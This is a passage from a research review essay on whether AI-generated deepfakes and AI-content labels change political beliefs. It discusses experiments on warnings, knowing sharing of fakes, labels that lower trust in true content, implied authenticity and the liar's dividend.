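The table gives the percentage of people who judged the person guilty on the basis of the video.

| Experiment | Control clip | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned viewers who thought the video was fake |
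|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 12.0% | not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 2: bribe | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| 3: eating meat | not tested | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

In the second experiment, the last column also includes people who saw only the generic warning.

About half the people who saw the specific warning still used the video to conclude that the person was guilty. The share was nearly the same among those who agreed that the video was fake. The groups were small, though. The 47.1% in the second experiment is 16 out of 34 people, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 31% to 63%.

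In the second experiment, the specific warning still removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's influence, as measured by average guilt ratings. The average rating was −0.29 for the control clip, 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 for the deepfake with the specific warning. Compared with the control clip, the deepfake therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with it.

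The remaining effect could still hurt someone. In the first experiment, people who watched the flagged deepfake rated Carter 1.3 points lower on the seven-point scale of suitability for public office than people who watched the control clip.

### Did those viewers really know?

The result for people who accepted that the video was fake is the most surprising, and it depends on what counts as accepting it. Clark and Lewandowsky counted anyone who answered "maybe", "probably" or "definitely". A viewer who thinks the video is maybe fake also thinks it is maybe real, and so can reasonably suspect that Carter is guilty. That viewer would appear in the last column of the table without having made an error. A stricter test would include only viewers who were certain the video was fake.

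Many participants seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who saw the flagged deepfake and thought it was fake, 22 mentioned the warning as a reason, while 32 mentioned features of the video, such as visual defects. Clark and Lewandowsky take this as a sign that people didn't fully trust the warning, which seemed to come from the social media platform. They suggest testing whether a warning from the police or an independent fact-checker would work better.

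The researchers raise another problem themselves, which is that Carter doesn't exist. Participants were judging a fictional man on the basis of a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have treated the video as the part of the story that told them what Carter did, in which case knowing it was fake would have given them little reason to disregard it.

Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out that some participants treated the confession as part of the plot, although none of the written explanations suggested confusion about the set-up. Those explanations are only mildly reassuring. One participant explained a guilty verdict by writing, "He admitted that he took the money", which could have come from someone who had forgotten the warning or someone who took the confession as the plot.

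A major advantage of using invented characters is that nobody had an opinion of John Carter before the experiment, so nobody was protecting a belief about him or hoping he was corrupt. Some participants may have thought that local officials often take bribes, but that view was presumably just as common among those who watched the control clip, and only 10% to 12% of them judged him guilty because of the video.

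Prior beliefs therefore can't explain why the confession kept its influence after it was flagged. If Democrats keep believing a flagged fake about a Republican, they may do so partly for the same reason that strangers kept believing the one about Carter. To show that political sympathy adds to this effect, researchers would have to find that flagged content keeps more of its influence, or keeps it for longer, when it fits people's politics.

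### Continued influence

Psychologists call it continued influence when information keeps affecting people's judgement after they learn that it is false. They were studying this long before deepfakes, for example in jurors who hear evidence that the judge then tells them to disregard.

One common explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, and each part of the model helps explain the others. A correction removes a part and leaves a gap. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* that people find such gaps uncomfortable and may fill them with whatever information they have, even information they know is unreliable.

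In their experiments, participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run crash involving an unidentified driver. It included a statement by Christian Whittaker, a fictional local politician, about the dangerous state of the road. Most participants then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed that she had seen Whittaker at the wheel, while a control group read only the briefing. Participants who dismissed the video had no other suspect.

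Each of the two experiments had 1,250 British participants, about 250 per group, so the results are much more precise than the earlier ones. Participants also saw a stronger warning, which stated that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was therefore likely to be false. This makes the warning a harm label as well as a process label. It appeared on its own for at least five seconds.

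In both experiments, the warning made people less inclined to think Whittaker guilty, but still more inclined than the control group. Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication. But it does show that the partial effect of a warning wasn't a chance result of small samples and also occurs when the person in the fake accuses somebody else.

Spearing and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a warning would work better if the witness seemed less credible. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that people tend to trust foreign accents less. The version with the Indian accent was more convincing. The researchers suspect that British participants could more easily hear that something was wrong with an artificial voice in their own accent.

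The second experiment instead used a voiceover that introduced the witness as either a respected local doctor or a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The bad reputation reduced the video's influence but didn't make the warning more effective. The warning lowered guilt ratings more when the witness was a doctor, perhaps because her accusation was more influential to begin with. Even with both the warning and the fraud convictions, the video had about half the effect it had with the doctor and no warning.

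A rough estimate from the published statistics suggests that, when the witness was a doctor, the warning by itself removed only about 30% of the video's effect, roughly half the proportion in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment. The statistics also imply that people who had seen the warning still judged Whittaker guiltier when the accuser was a doctor than when she was a fraudster. The woman in the video never made the accusation, so her reputation had no bearing on its reliability, and at least some of the warned participants were evidently still treating her as a witness.

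The idea of a gap fits the crash better than the bribe. People who disregard the deepfake still have to explain who was driving in the crash, but only the confession suggests that anyone bribed Carter, so disregarding it leaves nothing to explain. The video's remaining effect in his case needs another explanation, such as the vividness of watching a man confess, doubts about the warning, or people taking the video as part of the plot. A follow-up experiment could give participants another suspect for the crash and test whether the warning then removes the rest of the effect.

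### Disbelieved fakes of real politicians

Experiments that use deepfakes of real people avoid the problem of a fiction within a fiction, but viewers may already have opinions about those people. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes its method.

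More than 3,000 adults took part in three surveys over a week in 2021 and watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to attack immigrants. Both deepfakes contradicted what the politician was known for.

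Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politician after watching them. The videos didn't bring viewers closer to the opinions expressed in them. Americans, for example, were no more favourable to the riot after watching a deepfake of Pelosi defending it. Watching the video a second time damaged Pelosi's reputation further without making the speech more believable. Most of the damage in both countries had faded by the end of the week.

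This experiment did not test AI labels, but it is relevant to them because it shows what can happen to a politician's reputation when viewers already have the doubts that a label is supposed to raise. Viewers became suspicious mainly because the speeches were so out of character, and perhaps because the voices and images had small flaws.

The viewers whose support for Pelosi fell may not be the ones who disbelieved the video. Suppose one viewer in ten believed the speech and each of them marked her down by 40 points out of 100. Her average rating would fall by four points, even though viewers on average found the video hard to believe. An extreme fake could then do more harm than a plausible one because each person it fools lowers their rating of the politician by more.

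That might explain an earlier result from the University of Amsterdam. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) compared responses to deepfakes of a prominent Democrat among 1,187 people in the same two countries. Viewers found the implausible deepfakes less credible, but these did more damage to the politician.

The fact-checks in the later experiment count against this explanation. Some participants read a point-by-point correction straight after the video. According to Petrova, this made them even less likely to believe the video but didn't repair the politician's reputation. If the damage came only from people who believed the speech, it should have shrunk as belief did. The bad impression seems to have been at least partly separate from the belief. However, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) found that fact-checks could reduce the harm from deepfakes.

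The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politician beforehand, who also had the most approval to lose. The video went against their existing views, since it showed someone they liked saying something they probably found repellent. They had a motive to dismiss it and good reason to think it out of character, so one might have expected them to be the least affected.

People who already disliked Pelosi or Buma hardly changed their ratings, mostly because those ratings were already so low. This floor effect makes the experiment a poor guide to how a fake affects viewers who dislike its target but don't believe the fake. To test that, researchers would need a measure with more room to rise, such as belief in a specific accusation against the politician.

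## The case that partisans spread fakes without being deceived

In the deepfake experiments, researchers chose the video and asked viewers what they thought of it, but people on social media choose what to post, and their reasons may have little to do with whether it is real. Someone who posts a fake of a politician they despise may be making a joke or showing friends which side they are on. A person posting for these reasons already knows what an "AI-generated" label would disclose, or doesn't care.

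On this expressive account, political support and sharing would stay the same even if everyone read the label and believed it. A Democrat could repost the labeled walker picture to say that Trump is old, and other Democrats could enjoy it for that point without being deceived about the picture.

Some people who knowingly share fakes want others to believe them, as a campaign worker might when posting a realistic fake. Evidence that sharers know a picture is fake therefore doesn't show that their audience knows. A label would defeat an attempt to deceive, but wouldn't necessarily ruin a fake shared as a joke.

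### Corrections that changed beliefs but not support

The experiments most often cited for this view are about false statements by Donald Trump and predate realistic AI images. *Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017) describes one from November 2015, in which 1,776 Americans saw four true and four false statements that Trump had made while campaigning. One of the false ones was that vaccines cause autism. Only some participants saw Trump's name on the statements. All participants rated each statement from 0 to 10, read a short explanation of why it was true or false, and rated it again, either immediately or a week later.

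Attaching Trump's name to the statements made his Republican supporters believe them more and Democrats believe them less. Corrections lowered belief in the false statements in every group, including his supporters, although some of the belief came back within a week. The supporters' intention to vote for him fell slightly, but the change didn't depend on whether the statements had carried his name, so the researchers attributed it to ordinary fluctuation. In a second experiment, with 960 people in July 2016, his supporters' stated likelihood of voting for him fell by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

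Aird, Ecker and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does truth matter to voters?* that participants had also learned that half of Trump's statements were true, which could have made up for the damage. In *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, Swire-Thompson found that when corrected falsehoods considerably outnumbered confirmed facts, feelings towards politicians of both parties did cool, but by an extremely small amount.

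Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, avoided the problem by correcting a single claim. In September 2016 they gave two samples, of 1,203 and 2,983 people, an article about Trump's convention speech, which had suggested that crime was rising. Some versions added FBI figures showing a long-term decline in crime. In the smaller sample, Trump supporters' average belief that crime had risen was 4.17 on a five-point scale without the figures and 3.31 with them. The average was still only about 3.6 when the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing the figures.

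The fact-check lowered supporters' opinion of Trump by an estimated 0.10 points on a five-point scale in one sample and 0.21 in the other. Neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero, but given the published standard errors, the real drop could be nearly half a point, so the results don't establish that there was no effect. Supporters did take in the correction. Their belief about crime fell by almost a full point in both samples, even though they rated the article as less fair when it contained the fact-check.

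A second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, corrected Trump's claim about jobs leaving Michigan and Ohio. His supporters' belief that unemployment had risen there fell by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Five days later they were slightly less likely to say he had won the debate, but just as likely to say they would vote for him. Coppock (2023), summing up earlier research, calls the effects of fact-checks on attitudes toward the politician "minuscule at best".

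These voters' support evidently didn't depend on the claims that the researchers corrected. Someone who backs Trump because of taxes has little reason to switch to Hillary Clinton over a false claim about crime. But the experiments are only indirect evidence for the expressive account. Many of his supporters had been deceived, in the sense that they believed the claims until they read the correction, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to share anything. In the first Wittenberg experiment, the plain AI label had no clear effect on sharing. That result fits the expressive account better than the correction experiments do, but it could also mean that many people overlooked the label.

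### Excusing falsehoods from one's own side

Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024), in *When Truth Trumps Facts*, came closer to testing the account, because they told people that a politician's statement was false before asking about it. They ran six online surveys, mostly about divisive statements by Trump. MIT Sloan's *Flexible morals* (2024) reports average ratings from five of them, on a seven-point scale. Trump's supporters rated his statements 3.65 for being based on objective evidence, but 5.2 for being true. Non-supporters rated them about 2.75 for evidence and 2.2 for truth.

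The researchers conclude that supporters were endorsing a "deeper truth" behind the statements. But people believe many things literally without claiming to have objective evidence for them. A supporter who doubted the fact-check and thought there really were criminals in a caravan of migrants, as Trump had said, would give much the same ratings.

The answers to another survey question are harder to explain that way. Respondents were asked whether a politician's statement should rest on evidence or "send the right message about American priorities", and people in both parties cared more about the message when the politician was from their own party. One Biden voter knew Biden was wrong to say that COVID vaccines stop transmission, but defended the claim, saying that Biden was encouraging people to do the right thing and that most people knew the vaccines weren't perfect.

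Galak and Critcher, in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, measured whether people disbelieved a fact-check separately from whether they tolerated the falsehood. In their first four experiments, 1,839 Americans read a news story about Steve Wooley, a fictional state politician who had made a false claim about a policy such as the minimum wage. For some readers he was a Democrat and for others a Republican. Participants said whether they thought the claim was true, whether Wooley believed it, and whether he was justified in making it.

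People made excuses for their own side on all three questions. Even after the researchers adjusted for the first two answers, conservatives rated a Republican's falsehood at −0.13 on a scale from −3 (very much not justifiable) to +3, while liberals rated it at −0.94. Liberals rated a Democrat's falsehood at −0.22, while conservatives rated it at −0.75. So partisans disagreed about whether the falsehood was acceptable even when they agreed about what had happened. They were less lenient about falsehoods about a politician's own past, which suggests that they forgive falsehoods partly for serving the cause. Still, a rating near zero means "equally justifiable and unjustifiable", which falls short of approval.

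People can also excuse a falsehood by imagining circumstances in which it would be true. In *It Could Have Been True* (2018), Daniel Effron found that people condemned a falsehood less after thinking about how it could have been true, especially if it suited their politics. For example, they could excuse the false claim that Trump's inauguration drew a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's by imagining better weather. In *It Might Become True* (2022), which reported six studies with 3,607 participants, Helgason and Effron found that people also judged a falsehood less unethical after being asked to imagine how it might come true.

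Labeling a scene as AI-generated does not refute the excuse that it could easily have happened, because someone can believe that and still accept that the scene never took place.

### The girl with the puppy

After Hurricane Helene flooded parts of the south-eastern United States in September 2024, a picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat spread on X and Facebook. Some captions placed the child in North Carolina, according to Full Fact's *Image of distressed child holding puppy amid flooding appears AI-generated* (2024).

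Amy Kremer, who represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, posted the picture and wrote that it had been "seared into my mind". X users pointed out, including in a community note, that it was probably AI-made. Kremer replied, "I don't know where this photo came from and honestly, it doesn't matter," according to OPB's *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (2024). Xataka On reports that she kept the post up and called the picture "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through".

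404 Media reported the same attitude among other people who knew AI had made the picture. They didn't care, because the picture captured a "vibe" that was useful to them, namely that the Biden administration had botched the hurricane response. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown professor quoted by Michigan Public (2024), compared such images to fandom, a way for people to signal support for a candidate.

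Kremer's case only partly fits the account. Her first post reads as if she took the picture for a photograph, so she was probably deceived at first and then unmoved by the correction. Even her reply doesn't quite concede that the picture is fake. It also came after public criticism, when saying that the origin didn't matter was less embarrassing than admitting a mistake. The case doesn't show whether she would have posted the picture if it had been labeled from the start.

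Her reply is partly sound, because people in North Carolina were suffering and there was ample evidence of it without this picture. But the picture was also used to make a political claim. Digital Camera World's *Politicians distraught over AI image of child and puppy* reports that Buzz Patterson, a conservative columnist, captioned it "Our government has failed us again." Even a genuine photograph of a stranded girl would be weak evidence of how well the government had responded, so an AI label on this picture removes little support for that claim.

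Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, deleted his post after the community note appeared. He may have stopped believing the picture, or he may not have wanted to look foolish, but either way the note affected what he was willing to show his followers.

The jokes that followed were more purely expressive. After Hurricane Milton struck Florida the next month, X users mocked Kremer with their own AI pictures. Daily Dot describes one of an alligator comforting a crying girl in a boat, which hardly anyone would have needed a label to recognize as fake.

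### Disclosed fakes in the Texas Senate race

Campaigns have also begun to publish fakes that they label themselves. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released an ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, seems to read out his old social media posts. The committee said it had used AI to "visualize" him reading his own words and that the ad included a disclaimer. PolitiFact confirms that he wrote the posts, but the footage of him reading them is fake.

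For a viewer who already dislikes Talarico, the label does little to weaken the ad, because the evidence against him is his posts, which are real. But the fake performance also makes him seem to endorse today what he wrote years ago. In the clip described in Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), the fake Talarico reads a post calling radicalised white men the country's greatest terrorist threat, and then says, "So true. So true." Viewers can't tell from the words "AI-generated" which parts of the ad are his and which the NRSC made up.

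Viewers may not have noticed those words. The advocacy group Public Citizen called them "all but invisible" in *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* and thought the ad was meant to deceive. CNN's Daniel Dale notes in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the ad was the NRSC's first AI ad in which a fake candidate spoke so realistically for so long. The ad shows that a campaign was willing to disclose a fake in small print, but not that the audience knew it was fake and didn't mind.

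An earlier ad in the same race is better evidence for the expressive account. Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn for the Republican nomination, published an AI video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the disclaimer came only at the end, but the dancers moved unnaturally and people in the background had no faces. The dance illustrated Paxton's charge that Cornyn was too friendly with Democrats. Crockett's campaign responded to the charge itself, saying that most voters appreciate bipartisanship. A larger label would hardly have helped either politician, because the dispute was about Cornyn's relationship with Democrats rather than whether the dance was real.

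### Deceived sharers, careless sharers and onlookers

Survey answers can also be expressive, with people giving the answer that makes their side look good instead of the one they believe. Researchers call this cheerleading. Nyhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Khanna and Sood (2018) in which people gave more correct answers when they were paid for accuracy. This partly supports the expressive account, because fewer partisans may believe falsehoods that suit their side than surveys suggest.

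But cheerleading also weakens the evidence that corrections leave support unchanged. A Trump supporter who has just read a fact-check may feel that the survey is attacking Trump and refuse to rate him lower for that reason. Researchers can't solve this problem by paying for correct answers, because "How much do you like Trump?" has no correct answer. Respondents may also be siding with the politician when they tell a researcher that the message matters more than the evidence.

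Other people are deceived. PolitiFact found the image of the girl and her puppy in a Threads post that asked for prayers for North Carolina and Tennessee and made no political point. Geeng (2020) studied how people deal with false posts in their own feeds and found that some believe and reshare them despite good intentions.

Some of the most consequential political falsehoods also seem to be sincerely believed. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements*, reports one exception in the surveys by Kim and colleagues. People who had voted for Trump in 2016 tended to regard his claims of a stolen 2020 election as based on objective evidence. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that even Trump supporters changed their views about election fraud when shown fact-checks. A label on a fake video of ballot-stuffing could therefore correct a real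 mistake.

People may also share fakes out of carelessness. Pennycook and Rand describe a large gap between what people believe and what they will share. They attribute it largely to inattention, meaning that people share things they would doubt if they stopped to think, though the gap might look like evidence that people knowingly share falsehoods to express a view. A label could work on inattentive people simply by reminding them to think.

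Labels may also help people other than the sharer. If ten people knowingly post a fake and a thousand of their followers mistake it for a real photograph, the label is useful to those followers. A study of only the sharers would not measure this benefit.

### Telling knowing sharers from deceived ones

A repost looks the same whatever the sharer's motive, so researchers have to find out what the sharer believed at the time. They could adapt Galak and Critcher's questions and ask whether a camera recorded the scene, whether the event happened, and whether it is acceptable to post the picture anyway. Paying for correct answers to the first two would discourage partisans from giving answers they don't believe just to support their side. The questions should come before any label or community note, because people who learn that they shared a fake may claim they never cared whether it was real.

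An experiment could also show some people a label before they decide whether to share. Suppose 20% would share a picture without a label and 14% would share it with one. Then at least six of every 20 people who would have shared it, or 30%, decided not to because of the label. At most, the other 70% would knowingly post a fake, but the true figure could be lower because some of them may have missed the label or disbelieved it.

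The people who changed their minds weren't necessarily deceived either, because some may have been embarrassed to post something with a visible AI label. Researchers could separate these motives by showing the label privately to one group and telling another group that their followers would see it too. People who stop sharing after seeing a private label probably cared whether the picture was real. People who stop only when their followers can see the label were probably protecting their reputation or hoping to fool their followers. People who share the picture as a joke or to show loyalty should share it in both cases.

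## The case that labels spread doubt to true content

Critics argue that AI labels can do damage even when they fail to change a partisan's mind, because they also affect how people judge the true content in a feed.

The critics describe three harms. A label on a synthetic picture may lower belief in a true claim that the picture illustrates, such as a website's accurate story about Trump's health. Labels may also make unlabelled fakes look genuine, because viewers assume the platform would have marked them. And people who have learned to expect fakes have an excuse for rejecting real evidence. If a photographer had taken a real picture of Trump using a walker a week after Edwards's post, Trump's supporters could have called it AI-made too.

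Labels would directly cause people to believe true claims less and to trust unlabelled fakes more. It is less clear whether labels make people more likely to reject real evidence. People can reject it simply because they know convincing fakes exist, and a labelling system might either remind them of this or help settle whether the evidence is real.

### True claims under an AI label

Wittenberg and colleagues showed people only misleading posts, so their experiments couldn't detect any loss of belief in true claims. Some of the earliest evidence comes from *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024). Altay and Gilardi showed 1,976 Americans a set of 16 news headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true. ChatGPT had rewritten each headline, and each participant saw a mix of originals and rewrites.

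People who saw all the AI versions of the headlines labelled rated them 0.21 points less accurate, on a six-point scale, than people who saw them unlabelled. The drop was similar for true and false headlines. The researchers also labelled some of the original headlines as AI, as a faulty detector might, and ratings fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. Participants apparently reacted to the word "AI" whether or not AI had written the headline.

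These effects are small. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, so the AI label roughly cancelled that advantage. True headlines scored 1.32 points higher than false ones, a difference far larger than the AI label's effect. A "False" label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.58 points, nearly three times as much as the AI label, so people didn't treat the two labels as equivalent.

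A label that lowers belief in true and false content equally is useful only if most of the content it marks is false. Suppose readers take 0.2 points off each of 100 labelled headlines. If 70 are false, the false headlines lose 14 points of belief in total and the true ones lose 6. If 70 are true, the totals reverse and the label does more harm than good. A platform that labels everything made with AI can't control how much of it is false.

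Process labels may work worst on headlines, because learning that software wrote a summary tells readers little about whether the event happened. A label is more relevant when a picture is offered as proof. Yet *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same problem with images, based on two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. The labels made the AI images seem less authentic, as they should, but also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

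Some of that loss of belief is reasonable. Suppose a post correctly reports that a bridge has collapsed, but its picture of the wreckage is synthetic. A reader who believed the post because of the picture should be less sure once a label identifies the picture as synthetic. The reader's reasoning is sound, even though it leads away from the truth. The publisher could have prevented this by using a real photograph.

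The drop in belief is harder to justify when readers have other good evidence, such as a report from a news outlet they trust. Altay and Gilardi showed their headlines without a source, so participants had less information to judge them by than most readers would.

For *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 people in China in spring 2024 to read eight health posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four posts were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked, on subjects such as cancer-causing foods and eye disease. The survey software randomly placed a red notice above some posts, warning that the platform had detected AI-generated content.

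The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, but it raised the credibility of the rumours. The published coefficients imply a rise of roughly 0.7 points.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective, which makes a rumour sound factual, but also as cold, which makes a good explanation less appealing. They add that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones, though they didn't compare countries. Participants with more negative attitudes to AI marked down the accurate posts more heavily and, on the food posts, also gave the labelled rumours less of a boost.

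The choice of posts suggests a simpler explanation. After a pilot test, the researchers kept accurate posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and rumours that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the notice merely made readers less sure of their own judgement, they would rate both kinds of post closer to the middle of the scale. Accurate posts would then lose credibility and rumours would gain it, even if nobody thought AI was objective. Repeating the experiment with rumours that people find plausible would help separate the explanations. For now, the result is an outlier, since most experiments have found that AI labels lower belief in false content or leave it unchanged.

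### What a missing label suggests

Viewers have some reason to trust unlabelled content more when other content carries labels. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 realistic pictures in a feed are fake, and the platform labels 50 of them. About 5% of the unlabelled pictures (50 of 950) are then fake, compared with 10% of the whole feed. A viewer who trusts unlabelled pictures a little more will be right about 900 of them, but will also find the 50 missed fakes more convincing. Critics worry about this second result, which is called the implied authenticity effect.

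*Implied Authenticity Effect?* reports an experiment on whether labelling some images changes belief in unlabelled ones. The experiment used six real news photographs and six AI images, including one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In the groups with labels, only three of the AI images carried one, and the real photographs never did. After people had seen a label, their belief in the events shown in unlabelled pictures was 0.057 SD higher than in the group without labels (95% CI 0.014 to 0.100). This increase was about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect on the images it marked.

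Belief increased most clearly for the real photographs, where an increase is desirable. The increase for the unlabelled AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the two increases differed.

Labelling a fake reduced belief in it by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels on other pictures raised belief in an unlabelled fake by 0.011, or by 0.019 using the estimate for all unlabelled pictures. A rough comparison of these effects suggests that average belief in fakes would fall if the platform labelled more than about 11% to 17% of them, depending on which estimate is used.

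The calculation assumes that the increase stays the same however many fakes the platform labels, but people who rarely see labels may infer little from a missing one. It also counts all fakes equally, though the ones that escape labelling may be the most harmful, because people who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid labels.

Other experiments give mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that labelling only some images made the rest seem more authentic. But Altay and Gilardi found no clear change in ratings of unlabelled headlines, either in their first experiment or in a second with about 3,000 people. In *It Works When It Works*, greater suspicion offset the extra trust in unlabelled content. Labelling some pictures probably does make the others seem slightly more authentic, but a general rise in suspicion can hide this effect.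 Readers may also infer less from a missing label on text than from one on a picture.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

Real labelling systems miss some AI content and mark some human-made content as AI-generated. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested the effects of these errors with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged 24 posts, which paired true and false claims with AI and human-made images in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels from a system that was wrong on a third of the posts, making both kinds of error.

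Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that participants in the two groups with labels recognised 84.9% of false claims illustrated by AI images as false, compared with 82.1% in the group without labels. But participants who saw labels also believed fewer of the true claims illustrated by AI images, and more of the false claims illustrated by human-made images.

Across all the posts, people who saw no labels believed 43% of the true claims, and those who saw labels believed 41%. Both groups believed 28% of the false claims. The labels therefore reduced belief in true claims but not overall belief in false ones.

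The increased belief in false claims with human-made images is the most worrying result, because many of the oldest forms of deception use real photographs. For example, a caption can say that a flood photographed ten years ago happened yesterday. Participants may have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest another explanation, that looking out for AI distracted people from ordinary deception.

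The equal mix of posts makes it hard to say how the labels' benefits and harms would balance on a real platform. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they took false ones and rewrote the captions to make them true. If AI images usually accompany false claims, labels would bring more benefit and less harm on a real feed. The reverse would hold on a feed with many miscaptioned photographs. The researchers also told participants in the labelled groups that the platform flagged AI images, which ordinary users may not know.

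In the experiment, people recognised fewer AI-illustrated falsehoods when the system missed some AI images than when it labelled them all. The missing labels may have made the fakes more convincing, or people may have done worse only because they didn't get a warning. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the missed fakes with the same posts on a platform that uses no labels.

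Mistakes may also reduce trust in the labels. In focus groups before the survey, one participant said that a single error would end that trust. Still, about 76% of the survey participants in the labelled groups wanted such labels on real platforms. If users lost confidence in labels, they should also read less into a missing label, so both the benefit of labels and the implied authenticity effect would probably shrink.

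### Genuine evidence called fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor. Fouts dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were real.

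Schiff and colleagues ran five surveys of 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022 to test whether such claims work. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made offensive remarks. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. In most surveys, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

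The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician, compared with silence, in the two surveys that used both text and video.

| Politician's false claim | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 SD | +0.24 SD | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 SD | +0.21 SD | No clear effect | +0.14 SD |

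In the first survey, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response from the politician said they would not support them. Among those who saw either false claim, the figure was 32% to 34%.

People who had watched the video were harder to persuade, except in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support even among them. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in the first survey. Growing awareness of deepfakes may explain the change, but the later survey also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Both surveys took place before easy tools for making realistic video became widespread, and a false claim that a video is AI-made may well be more believable now.

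As one would expect, blaming opponents worked best on people from the politician's own party, whose support rose by 0.28 SD after text reports of the scandal. But it also raised support by 0.17 SD among people from the other party, who had little reason to want the politician cleared. A wish to protect one's own side may explain some of the difference between the groups, but it can't explain the other party's increase.

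It is also unclear whether the claims worked by changing beliefs about the scandal. In the final survey, 44% of people who saw no response from the politician believed the remarks were real, compared with about 35% of those who saw a false claim. Earlier surveys asked a vaguer question and found no clear change in belief, even though support for the politician rose. Some participants may have liked a politician who fought back, whatever they thought of the facts.

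The evidence that AI is responsible for the dividend is also weak. In the text versions, where the claims worked consistently, the politician called the story "false and misleading" and didn't mention deepfakes. In another of the surveys, this response won 0.06 SD more support than a plain denial, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fear of misinformation may therefore add little to the benefit of denying a story, which politicians have always been able to do. Plain denials may also work better than they used to because people now expect misinformation, but the survey couldn't test this.

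None of the participants saw AI labels, so the surveys don't show whether labels increase the liar's dividend. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) list labels and watermarks among the possible remedies, provided that people understand and trust them. They also acknowledge that drawing attention to deepfakes can increase uncertainty and distrust. A labelling system could plausibly both help and increase distrust.

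### A real speech with a deepfake warning

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, came closer to testing a false label. They showed 788 Dutch people a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, speaking for the European Commission, called for joint European action on climate change. Some participants then read a fabricated fact-check saying the video contained inaccurate claims. Others read one that called the video a deepfake and said the "climate lobby" had used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth. The rest saw no fact-check that day.

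Both fact-checks, the deepfake accusation and the accusation of inaccurate claims, made the video less credible, and it was still less credible three days later. In a pilot with 108 people, the video's average credibility on a seven-point scale was 4.37 without a fact-check and 3.78 with the deepfake accusation. Participants in the main experiment found the deepfake accusation less believable than the other, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much.

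A false warning on a real speech did not change support for the climate policy, just as an accurate label in the British experiment did not change support for basic income. Labels may therefore harm true content and protect against fakes in the same limited way, by lowering trust in the item without changing people's opinion of the policy.

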